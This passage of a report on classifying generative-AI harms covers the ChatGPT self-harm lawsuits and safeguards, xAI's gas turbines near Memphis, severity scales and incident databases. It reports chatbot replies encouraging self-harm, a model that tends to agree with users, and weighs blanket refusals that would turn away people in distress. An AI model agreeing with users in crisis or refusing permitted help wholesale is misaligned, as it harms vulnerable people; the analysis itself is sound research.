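| Safeguards weaken in a long conversation | Model | Train and test on long conversations | Safe responses up 50% in OpenAI's tests, from an unknown starting rate |
| Warning signs are spread over separate chats | Application | Safety summaries | Safe responses up 39% in OpenAI's tests, also from an unknown rate |
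| The application treats children as adults | Application | Age checks, teen settings, parental controls | OpenAI reports "encouraging engagement" from families but no effect on harm |
| An isolated user relies on the chatbot | Use | Break reminders, crisis lines, alerts to a trusted contact | No published effect on harm |

All the figures in the table come from OpenAI, which has an interest in the results. They measure the chatbot's answers, and nobody has published evidence that fewer people came to harm. The clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. They would have agreed 50% of the time if each had marked half of the answers undesirable at random, so their ratings are informative but quite noisy.

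Mathias Habib died about six months after OpenAI reported the October improvements. If his family's account is correct, the fixes failed in his case. One death doesn't show that they were useless. A 65% reduction still leaves 35% of the bad responses, and so many people are in distress each week that even a low failure rate affects some of them.

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had also begun to send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which it said apply safety rules more consistently. This changes the system, but it relies on a difference between models. It also depends on the same detection as the other safeguards, because a conversation that isn't flagged stays with the model already handling it.

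### What an age check can do

The Raines asked the court to order age verification, parental consent for minors and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The simplest age check is to ask for a date of birth, which a child can make up. An application can also estimate age from how someone writes and what they ask about, or require an identity document. Requiring a document is more accurate, but it excludes adults who don't have one and creates a store of sensitive data.

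Age estimation produces errors in both directions. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and a system correctly identifies 90 of them but mistakes 5% of the adults for children. It would give teen settings to 90 children and 45 adults, and leave 10 children with adult settings. The company could catch more of those 10 by treating users of uncertain age as children, but it would then restrict more adults or have to ask them for documents.

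Five of the early coordinated cases concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Even with a perfect age check, teen settings could have applied to only the two youngest, so a remedy for the other three would have to work for adults.

Parental controls work only if a parent turns them on. OpenAI introduced them in September 2025, and they can alert a parent if a teenager seems to be in distress. But Mathias Habib's father said the family had felt their son was "totally safe" and weren't worried. Such families are unlikely to look for parental controls, so protections that are on by default will reach more children. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, but it has not yet published evidence of its effect on self-harm.

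### Why refusing to talk can also do harm

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so those 30 or so people might have recovered without Replika. It also couldn't include anyone who had died. Still, their reports are the same kind of evidence as a family's belief that a chatbot made someone worse, and anyone classifying harms who accepts one should take the other seriously.

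Under the old rule that the Raines favour, ChatGPT would have answered any mention of self-harm with something like "I can't answer that." This would have prevented the replies they complain about, but it would also have turned away a person who might have been telling someone for the first time. According to OpenAI's court filing, Adam told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people in his life and that they had ignored him. If that is accurate, a refusal could have felt like another rejection. It could also have sent him back to his family, and nobody can know which would have happened.

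Talking about suicide is not dangerous in itself, at least between people. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers or clinicians had asked about them. Those people were answering a careful question from a human. The finding therefore supports letting a chatbot ask how someone is, but not letting it exchange 300 messages a day with them.

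Ending every flagged conversation would also cut off people who were never in danger, such as a nurse, a novelist or someone whose brother has died. The hypothetical detection system, which wrongly flags 5 users in 10,000, would cut off about 400,000 such people a week.

A chatbot can refuse to give information about methods and still respond to the person's feelings and suggest someone to contact. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to do this, and the lawsuits are largely about whether it did so well enough. The Raines argue that instructions to stay in the conversation and to avoid encouraging self-harm contradict each other. Human crisis counsellors do both every day, so the instructions are compatible in principle, but a model that tends to agree with users may be bad at following both.

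A chatbot could reduce the total number of deaths and still cause some. Suppose its conversations with people in distress prevent 240 deaths and cause 120. There would be 120 fewer deaths overall, but each death it caused would still be an individual harm. The net effect matters when deciding whether to withdraw the chatbot, but deciding what to fix requires examining the deaths it caused.

### A sudden harm with a slow build-up

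If a chatbot's reply encourages someone in crisis to harm themselves, the harm can follow within minutes. A reader of the transcript could identify that reply, and the person might have lived without it. This part of the harm is immediate by the earlier definition.

The Raines also describe a long build-up. Their lawyers say that in January 2025 Adam had a few dozen chats a day with ChatGPT, 1.6% of which contained self-harm language. This rose to 200 chats a day and 11% by March, then 300 a day and 17% in April. If "a few dozen" means 36, the number of chats with self-harm language rose almost ninetyfold, from about one every two days to about 51 a day, while their share of all chats rose tenfold. This meets the test for an accumulating harm, because deleting any one of those chats would have left his reliance on ChatGPT about the same.

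The lawyers link this increase to OpenAI's rule change in February. The timing fits, but it is weak evidence. Adam might have talked more about self-harm because he was getting worse for other reasons. To test the lawyers' explanation, OpenAI could check whether similar users also started sending many more messages about self-harm right after the change.

A classifier should therefore record two harms here, one immediate and one slow, with different remedies. Blocking a dangerous reply deals with the immediate harm. Dealing with the slow one requires a system that tracks the trend, since there may have been no single alarming message in February. An incident report that gives only the date of the last conversation leaves out the period when intervention would have been easiest.

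### When it becomes a group harm to minors

Each death or injury would be an individual harm if the families can show that ChatGPT left the person worse off than the baseline. Having several victims under 18 doesn't by itself make this a group harm. Two of the five people in the early wrongful-death claims were minors, but parents may be more likely than other relatives to read a dead person's chats and sue. Nobody has published how many of ChatGPT's users are minors, so we can't calculate a rate from these cases.

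To test for a group harm, researchers could run the same simulated conversation twice, changing only the user's stated age from 15 to 35, and compare the answers. If the 15-year-old gets worse answers, the application treats minors worse. Even identical answers could harm minors more, just as dieting advice that suits most adults can endanger a teenager who has recovered from anorexia. Measuring that difference in harm requires data on what happened to users, which OpenAI would have to share with outside researchers under strict privacy rules.

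The states suing OpenAI already treat children as a group, because they accuse the company of reassuring parents while exposing their children to danger. That could be unlawful even if ChatGPT harms adults at the same rate. On present evidence, a group harm to minors is plausible and serious enough to justify stronger default protections for them, but no one has measured its size.

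## Worked case: environmental damage

Evidence of environmental damage comes from electricity meters, permits and air measurements, and most of it covers whole buildings rather than individual conversations. Transcripts, where an investigator could start in the self-harm case, are no help here because they don't show whether a wind farm or a gas turbine powered the computer that generated the answer.

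### Three parts of the footprint

Training consumes electricity even if nobody ever uses the model, so the resulting harm belongs to the model. Each request consumes a little more, depending on what the user asks for, and that harm comes from use. The total demand for data centres, power and water belongs at the ecosystem level because it comes from many companies and many kinds of work.

| Part | Level | How people measure it | What they often leave out |
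| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Model | Power the machines draw, multiplied by hours of training | Failed runs, experiments, making the chips |
| Each request | Use | Energy of the machines behind a product, divided by the number of requests | Idle machines, cooling, networks, training |
| Total demand | Ecosystem | Company reports, meter readings and estimates based on equipment | Generative AI's share, and who lives nearby |

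In 2024 NIST compared training one language model with 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York. That comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because models and chips have changed so much.

The French developer Mistral AI published a lifecycle analysis of its model Mistral Large 2 in 2025. Its *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* puts the total at 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e, which counts other greenhouse gases as equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide) and 281,000 cubic metres of water. These figures cover both training and 18 months of use, so they can't be compared with a figure for training alone. According to TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create*, training and use made up 85.5% of the emissions and 91% of the water. The rest includes making the hardware, which Carbone 4, a consultancy that worked on the analysis,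 describes as significant but hard to measure for lack of data.

Mistral also estimates that each additional response of 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) emits 1.14 grams of CO₂e and consumes 45 millilitres of water. Adding a share of training emissions to that figure requires knowing how many responses the model will give over its lifetime. Suppose training emitted 10,000 tonnes. That would add 10 grams per response if the model gave a billion responses, almost nine times Mistral's figure, but only 0.1 grams if it gave 100 billion.

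### What one request uses

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, estimated that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, about as much as nine seconds of television. They measured the energy Google's machines used and divided it by the number of prompts. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle machines kept ready for busy periods 0.02, and cooling and other overheads 0.02. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres, as many earlier studies in effect did, would have given 0.10 Wh. The estimate excludes training, networks outside the data centre and the user's phone or laptop.

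They chose the median because a few very demanding prompts can pull the average up. The median is useful for describing a typical prompt but not for calculating total electricity use. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one uses 24 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh but the average is about 0.48 Wh, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts misses about half the electricity.

Google's estimate of 0.03 grams of CO₂e per median prompt depends on how it counts the clean power it buys. The estimate includes a share of the emissions from making the hardware, and 0.023 grams from electricity. Google calculates the electricity emissions at 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which gives it credit for those purchases. Without that credit, its 2024 average was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, which would raise the electricity emissions to 0.083 grams per prompt. The figure of 0.26 millilitres of water covers cooling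 at the data centres but not the water that power stations use.

Mistral's reported emissions per response are 38 times Google's, and its reported water use is about 170 times Google's. The companies measured different things, and Mistral's 400-token response may be longer than the typical Gemini answer, so these figures don't rank the two fairly. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that a ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh on average, but Elsworth and colleagues point out that he didn't explain what that figure includes.

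Newer kinds of use need far more energy. *TokWatt* (2026) is a database of published estimates that also records what each one includes.

| Task | Reference figure (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Multiple of a chat answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3.5 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 |
| One task delegated to an agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 |
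| One coding-agent session | 321 | 41–1,200 | 940 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 6,300 |

The last three figures each rest on only one or two estimates, so they give little more than an idea of scale. The reasoning range is wide partly because prompts differ so much. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites 33.8 Wh for a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 tokens of input, 1,500 of output and a high reasoning setting. For video, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, gives only a rough scale. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA, April 2026) groups video generation with reasoning and agents, all of which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text.

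Energy estimates for agents are uncertain because agents repeatedly reread their earlier work. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that 94.8% of the tokens in coding agents' sessions were text that the system had already processed and stored. Reading stored text takes less energy than processing new text. If it took a tenth as much, an analyst who counted every token at the full rate would overestimate the energy almost sevenfold. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that energy use generally rose with the complexity of the agent's set-up. A deployer can therefore reduce this part of the footprint by choosing a simpler set-up.

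### From one prompt to every data centre

Suppose people send 2.5 billion prompts a day and each uses as much energy as Google's median:

2.5 billion × 0.24 Wh = 600 megawatt-hours a day

600 megawatt-hours × 365 = 219 gigawatt-hours a year

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (485,000 gigawatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. That is about 2,200 times as much as the prompts did, and about 1.5% of world demand. The agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, or around 3% of world demand.

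Both figures can be right. Most of the gap is electricity used for other work, such as email, video streaming and banking. According to the IEA, electricity use by all data centres rose 17% in 2025, or about 70 terawatt-hours, while use by data centres focused on AI rose 50%. If the other data centres didn't use less than before, the AI-focused ones added at most about 70 terawatt-hours and so used at most about 210 that year.

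Even 210 terawatt-hours would be almost 1,000 times the electricity used for the prompts, partly because the prompt estimate counts every prompt as a median text prompt and leaves out training, images, video and agents. If a million developers used coding agents 250 days a year at *TokWatt*'s reference figure, they would use about 540 gigawatt-hours, more than twice as much as the 2.5 billion daily prompts use in a year.

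The sum is good evidence that ordinary text chats are a small part of the problem, but not that generative AI as a whole is. Dividing the total for all data centres by the number of prompts would be the opposite mistake. It would give about 530 Wh per prompt, over 2,000 times Google's estimate, and would attribute the energy used by other services, such as email, to chatbot users.

### The gas turbines near Memphis

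Global totals also don't show where the damage happens. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that runs the chatbot Grok, gets its power from gas turbines about 1.5 kilometres away in Southaven, Mississippi. Its owner, xAI (now part of SpaceX), started with 18 temporary turbines in summer 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). By August 2026 there were 69, according to state records cited in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026), and only 14 of them had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

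Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help to form ozone and fine particles. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two satellites to measure one of these gases, nitrogen dioxide. They subtracted the amount in the air over similar areas 10 to 20 kilometres away from the amount within 5 kilometres of the turbines, and compared 2026 with the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July, this difference rose by about half the earlier average level near the site. Among 656 US urban locations, no other increase since 2020 was as unusual for its location.

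The turbines are very probably the cause. The excess grew as xAI added turbines, it spread downwind, and it was largest when the wind was weak. Two nearby power plants could have produced it only by emitting about 75 times as much as they did.

How much the turbines emit is much less certain.

| Estimate | Nitrogen oxides, kg per hour | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permit for a permanent plant on the site | 47 | Limits for 41 turbines, all with SCR |
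| NAACP complaint, April 2026 | About 175 | Potential emissions of 27 turbines |
| Qiang and colleagues | 216 | Turbine models and running time, April–July 2026 |
| Gauld and colleagues | 870, give or take 165 | Satellite measurements after February 2026 |

The two studies' estimates differ by a factor of four. Gauld and colleagues tested their method on seven power plants with exhaust monitors and found that its results were too low, so they multiplied their Southaven estimate by 1.78. Without this correction, their estimate would be 489 kilograms an hour, still more than twice the other study's.

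Their figure implies that turbines without SCR emit at least 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour. Similar turbines elsewhere emitted about 0.37 grams when engineers tested their exhausts. Either the Southaven turbines are much dirtier, or the satellite estimate is too high. Qiang and colleagues checked their estimate against gas deliveries to the site, which gave 181 to 309 kilograms an hour. But that check relies on the same kind of exhaust test, so it is better evidence of how much gas the turbines burn than of how cleanly they burn it. Continuous monitors on the exhausts would show how much the turbines emit, but Mississippi doesn't require them for the temporary turbines.

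### Who breathes the pollution

About 116,000 people live in the area where Qiang and colleagues found the clearest increase. Two thirds of them are in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. Of these residents, 76% are Black and 27% live below the poverty line, compared with 52% and 18% in Shelby County (which includes Memphis) and 33% and 10% in DeSoto County (which includes Southaven). The exhaust harms whoever breathes it, so the disparity comes from where the turbines are and which way the wind blows. A classifier should record a harm to a local group and note that Black and poorer residents are more exposed.

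Qiang and colleagues estimate that the emissions cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, over 80% of them outside Mississippi. Half occur more than about 150 kilometres away, because the fine particles take hours to form. The estimate nearly doubles when it uses a more recent study of how particles affect death rates. It leaves out asthma, ozone and the particles that the turbines emit directly. If the higher satellite estimate is right and deaths rise in proportion to emissions, there would be about 18 deaths a year. Nobody can identify the people who die, so the deaths can be seen only in statistics, like the interviews lost to a biased hiring model.

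The harm attributed to the turbines also depends on the baseline. If Colossus 2 had taken the same electricity from the grid, coal plants would have supplied some of it. In the main model that Qiang and colleagues used, the turbines cause 3.6 times as much health damage from nitrogen oxides as grid power, but about the same damage overall when sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included. On that comparison, the turbines mainly change who is harmed. But grid connections can take years, so the realistic alternative may have been a smaller data centre or none, in which case all the deaths would count as harm from the turbines.

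The harm doesn't fit neatly into any of the three levels. Grok would give the same answers if xAI had trained and run it on cleaner power, so the cause is neither in the model nor in how people use it. "Ecosystem" is the closest label, because the site's power demand comes from many users and training runs combined. But one company chose these turbines, and an incident report should record that choice. Fitting SCR to the turbines that lack it would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths.

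Whether SCR looks worth its cost depends on whose deaths an analyst counts and over how many years. On a new turbine, the health benefits take nine or ten years to cover the cost, while Mississippi's exemption was for turbines that stay less than one year. Over 30 years, the benefits are about one and a half times the cost if deaths in every state are counted, but less than a third of the cost if only deaths in Mississippi are.

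### The lawsuit over permits

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary on 14 April 2026. NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they installed 27 turbines without the permits that the federal Clean Air Act requires, and that the turbines could each year emit a total of about 1,700 US tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Actual emissions may be lower if the turbines run only part of the time. The NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Residents have sued separately over the noise.

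In July 2025 Mississippi's regulator told xAI that its turbines didn't need permits because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. The US Justice Department also tried to end the air pollution lawsuit, arguing that the data centre supports military operations and that the lawsuit threatens national security (Mississippi Free Press, *Trump administration backs xAI in Southaven air pollution lawsuit*).

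Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, reports that Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's attempt on 19 October. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, summarises her 30 October opinion, which also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's view does not bind the court. These rulings let the case continue, but they are not a final judgment that xAI broke the law. A missing permit would not prove that anyone fell ill, and a company can harm its neighbours even if it has every permit.

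### Fast pollution and slow warming

The same turbines also emit carbon dioxide, which does its damage on a very different timescale. Nitrogen dioxide reaches the nearest homes within minutes and disappears from the air within hours or days, so most of the new exposure would probably end within days if xAI switched the turbines off. Some of the harm develops more slowly, since years of breathing fine particles raise the risk of heart and lung disease.

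Carbon dioxide, by contrast, builds up for as long as the turbines run, so its harm is accumulating. The harm is also societal, because everyone shares the climate. The figures from Qiang and colleagues imply that the turbines produced about 590 megawatts on average from April to July. A turbine of this type emits roughly half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a year at that rate would add about 2.6 million tonnes. That is less than 0.01% of the world's annual emissions, and warming would be almost the same without it.

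The two harms need different evidence and different remedies. A monitor in south Memphis could detect the nitrogen dioxide, but no instrument could pick out the warming from one data centre, so anyone classifying that harm has to rely on an emissions total and climate science. SCR would help the neighbours a lot but wouldn't help the climate, because it doesn't remove carbon dioxide. Buying clean power in another state could reduce the company's reported emissions without changing the air in Memphis.

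Water use is also mostly a local matter. The 2.5 billion daily prompts would use about 650 cubic metres of water a day for cooling at Google's rate per prompt. That amount is trivial when spread across the world but could matter to one dry town. Google says that new data centres where water is scarce will use air cooling, which saves water but can use more electricity.

### Whether efficiency gains outrun growing demand

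Efficiency gains have not so far stopped AI's electricity use from growing. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used for Google's median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, mostly because of improvements to the models. The IEA finds that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, and the agency expects their electricity use to triple by 2030.

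If energy per task falls to a tenth and total energy still rises by half, the machines must be doing 15 times as much work. The number of active users at the major companies only tripled, so the remaining fivefold increase would have to come from more use per person, heavier tasks and more training. This calculation is rough because the tenfold fall applies to a given task, and people keep switching to harder ones. The median prompt's energy use can't be used to measure that switch. If a tenth of Gemini's users moved from short questions to long research tasks, the median might hardly change while the total rose sharply.

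Economists call increased use "rebound" when it happens because efficiency has made something cheaper. If the energy needed for a video halves and people then make three times as many videos, total energy rises by 50%. But growth after an efficiency gain isn't necessarily rebound. People may be using agents more because agents have improved, and they might have done so even at last year's prices. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare similar users who face different prices.

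Efficiency still matters, since without it the same work would have taken far more electricity. But it may not reduce total electricity use while power and chips are scarce, because a company that can't get a bigger grid connection has a good reason to use a more efficient model to serve more customers with the power it already has. The IEA thinks such shortages are holding back growth now and that demand could exceed its central projection after 2030.

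### Whether AI saves more emissions than it causes

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules (3,600 terawatt-hours) of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. This is nearly four times what the agency expects all data centres to use in 2030. The agency also projects that data centres will cause about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, around 2% of those from the electricity sector. On these figures, AI could apparently save much more energy than it uses.

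But the savings are only potential and depend on companies overcoming barriers such as a lack of digital skills and poor data, while the data centres are already drawing power. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that weak policy support is also holding back adoption. The agency also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which could cancel much or all of the 3% saving.

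The environmental benefits and harms also come from different software. Many of the benefits would come from tools that adjust industrial machinery or manage electricity grids, which needn't be generative. A better control system at a cement works doesn't reduce an image generator's emissions. It makes more sense to compare each application with its own baseline. If a delivery company's route planner prevents 100 tonnes of fuel emissions a year and causes one tonne, it reduces emissions overall. But that reduction doesn't help someone in south Memphis who breathes exhaust from the power supply.

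### Dividing a data centre's footprint

Many data centres run generative AI alongside other work, and there are several reasonable ways to divide the electricity between them. Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year: 50 for AI chips, 30 for ordinary servers and 20 for cooling both.

- Dividing the cooling in proportion to the machines' electricity gives AI 62.5 gigawatt-hours.
- Dividing everything by revenue gives AI 40, if it brings in 40% of the company's income.
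- Counting only what the company would save by closing the AI service gives something between 50 and 70, depending on how much of the cooling it could then switch off.

The first method is usually best for describing a footprint, because it follows physical electricity use and the shares add up to the total. The third is better for deciding whether to build or close a service. Revenue is a poor measure of pollution, since a price rise would increase AI's share even if no more gas were burned.

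None of these methods separates generative AI from other AI. The same chips can generate an essay or select an advertisement, and the IEA applies its "AI-focused" label to whole data centres rather than to the tasks they run. Google's method solves part of this problem by matching each machine to the jobs it runs and assigning reserve machines to the product that needs them, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation without the company's records.

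The harder question at Colossus 2 is how to divide the turbines' pollution between training Grok and answering its users. If most of it comes from training, a drop in Grok's use will do little for the neighbours in the short run, though it may make xAI less willing to train the next version. xAI could publish the split. The neighbours' exposure doesn't depend on it, so someone classifying the harm can record it now and mark the split as unknown.

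## Rating severity and checking against incident records

Exhaust from the turbines near Memphis and a recipe app's bad advice about rice can both make people ill, but few people would give them the same priority. Comparing such harms requires rating how likely each one is, how badly it hurts each person, how many people it reaches, how long it lasts and whether it can be undone. Records of past incidents help check these ratings, but they cover some kinds of harm much better than others.

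### From hazard to disaster

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has five terms for how serious an AI-related event is. Perset and Aranda (2024) proposed them in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. The table applies the terms to invented examples involving a hospital transcription tool.

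| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | Could plausibly lead to an incident | The tool invents a penicillin allergy, and a nurse deletes it the same day |
| Serious hazard | Could plausibly lead to a serious incident or disaster | The tool leaves out a real allergy, and a pharmacist notices in time |
| Incident | Harms health, rights, property, communities or the environment, or disrupts critical infrastructure | A patient gets a weaker antibiotic and is ill for three extra days |
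| Serious incident | Kills someone, or does serious harm of one of these kinds | A patient dies of an allergic reaction |
| Disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope | A faulty update deletes allergies from every record in a region, and the hospitals can't treat everyone who falls ill |

The terms reflect both whether harm has happened and how bad it is or could be, so an event lower in the table isn't always more urgent. The missing allergy harmed nobody, but it deserves attention before the three days of illness because the pharmacist might not notice next time.

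The definitions set no numerical thresholds, and Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what counts as serious. Ten poisonings could overwhelm a clinic on a small island but not a city hospital. The definitions include a "series of events" so that small incidents can add up to a serious one. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts as serious only if it is irreversible. Read literally, this makes a week-long power cut an ordinary incident unless it kills someone or causes another serious harm.

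Perset and Aranda also list eleven dimensions of harm, including its geographic scale, whether it can be measured, whether it is reversible and whether it happens once or accumulates. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, propose a reporting form with 29 items. Only seven are mandatory, including severity and type of harm. The number of deaths, injuries or people affected is optional, and no item covers how long the harm lasts or whether it is reversible. Anyone who uses the form to compare harms should add items for both.

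Some severity scales already include duration. The World Health Organization's scale for harm to patients has five classes: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used it to rate how much harm wrong clinical decisions could do. Its "severe" class covers major permanent or long-term harm, so a rater who scores an injury as severe because it is permanent, and then adds points because it is irreversible, counts the same fact twice.

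### Why multiplying ratings can mislead

Assessors often rate a risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. A group of hospitals might do this for two risks from its transcription tool.

| Risk (invented figures) | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool misspells 10,000 names a year, and a clerk spends a minute correcting each | 5 | 1 | 5 |
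| A faulty update, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each year, deletes allergies and kills 100 patients | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The two risks differ in size even though their scores are equal. The misspellings take up about 167 hours of work a year. The update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100 people, an average of 0.1 deaths a year. If the hospitals value preventing a death at $10 million and an hour of a clerk's time at $30, the misspellings cost $5,000 a year and the update costs an average of $1 million, 200 times as much.

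The error comes from treating ranks as quantities. *AI Harmonics* (2025) points out that people may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, but disagree about how much worse. Multiplying ranks can give the wrong order even when the steps are regular. If each step on either scale meant a tenfold increase, a risk rated 3 for both likelihood and severity would have the same average harm as one rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, but their scores would be 9 and 5.

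One solution is to keep the two ratings separate and review every risk above a certain severity, however unlikely it is. Another is to use the worst rating instead of a total. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) does this for medical advice from language models. On its scale from 0 to 5, telling a patient to stop taking insulin is a 5, and suggesting a saline rinse from a pharmacy is a 1. An answer's overall rating is that of its most severe problem. An answer with one severe problem therefore gets the same rating as an answer with six, so the method also counts the kinds of problem in each answer.

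Assessors who have real quantities can use them instead of ranks, as in the hospital example, but the likelihood of a rare event is usually uncertain. If the chance of the faulty update were really 1 in 100, its average cost would be $10 million a year. An average also doesn't show whether 100 deaths are spread over many years or occur in one week, which could overwhelm the hospitals, so the worst plausible outcome is worth reporting alongside it.

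### A study of 499 incidents

Incident records can show whether a classification omits a kind of harm or is wrong about where it tends to arise. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 publicly reported incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They included every incident they found there in which generative AI was at fault. They excluded the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor because it selects entries automatically and defines incidents more broadly.

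Two of the researchers practised together on a tenth of the cases, then coded the rest separately and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. For each incident they recorded up to two harms, up to two kinds of victim and every failure that contributed. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, add up to more than 100% because some incidents involved several failures.

| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Share | Most common failure |
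| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% | Hallucination (56) |
| Design | 112 | 22% | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | 2% | Uses the developer didn't anticipate (6) |

Most of the incidents harmed people who weren't using the system. The most common category was harm to autonomy, which includes impersonation with deepfakes, and in all but one of those cases the victim was a person or organisation other than the user. When users were harmed, the most common failure was hallucination. A safety test that measures only harm to users would therefore miss most of the harm in these records.

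Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, which covered 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI and found that the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the different results to differences between generative and traditional AI. That is plausible, since a deepfake usually targets someone other than the person who makes it. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, which may explain some of the difference.

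Developers may still have been able to do something about the 60% of incidents attributed to use. The coders looked for the source closest to the harm, which is often a person's decision. But someone who makes a sexual deepfake also needs a model that can produce one, and wherever Li and colleagues could identify the "nudification" tool, it relied on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. In an early version of the paper, they wrote that use-related issues "caused" most incidents. In the version published in October 2025, they wrote only that the incidents were "associated with" such failures, which is the strongest claim that news reports can support.

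If a report didn't say whether anyone had come to harm, the coders assumed someone had. In one case a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the coders treated the advice as wrong although nobody had established that it was. Some of the 499 cases may therefore be hazards by the OECD's definition.

The records also included a harm that was absent from earlier lists. Several magazines closed their online submission pages after receiving a flood of poor AI-generated stories. Li and colleagues added the category "overburdening ecosystems" to cover this harm.

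### What developers and researchers expect

Developers often publish a model card, a short document that describes a model and its limitations. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. It also compared the risks in the cards with 967 risks from the academic and industry frameworks in MIT's AI Risk Repository, and with 869 real events from the AI Incident Database.

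| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' risk lists | Real incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Most of the risks in the model cards concerned bias and toxic content (44%) or a model's failures and limitations (37%). These categories made up 27% and 24% of real incidents, so developers were right to worry about them. But developers rarely mentioned malicious use, which accounted for more than a fifth of incidents.

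GPT-4o sorted the risks and incidents into categories. When Rao and colleagues tested it on the MIT list, it matched the human labels 83% of the time, and many of the mismatches involved malicious use or misinformation. Classification errors could therefore explain a gap as small as the one between 10% and 13%, but the gap between 4% and 22% is harder to explain by such errors.

Rao and colleagues say that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. This is more convincing for developers than for researchers, whose 17% for malicious use is fairly close to 22%. The columns count different things. A list of risks may include deepfake fraud once, while a database has an entry for each case submitted, so the percentages needn't match even if the list is complete. Rao and colleagues don't fault researchers for paying so much attention to socioeconomic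 and environmental harms, because these take longer to appear and are less likely to make the news.

### Why a low count is weak evidence against a slow harm

The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it is "sudden". A gradual loss of skill or a rise in emissions is not a single event, so it rarely gets an entry. Only three of the 499 incidents involved the resources that generative AI consumes. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) covers 1,498 incidents, of which 567 (38%) involved malicious actors and 24 (under 2%) involved socioeconomic or environmental harm.

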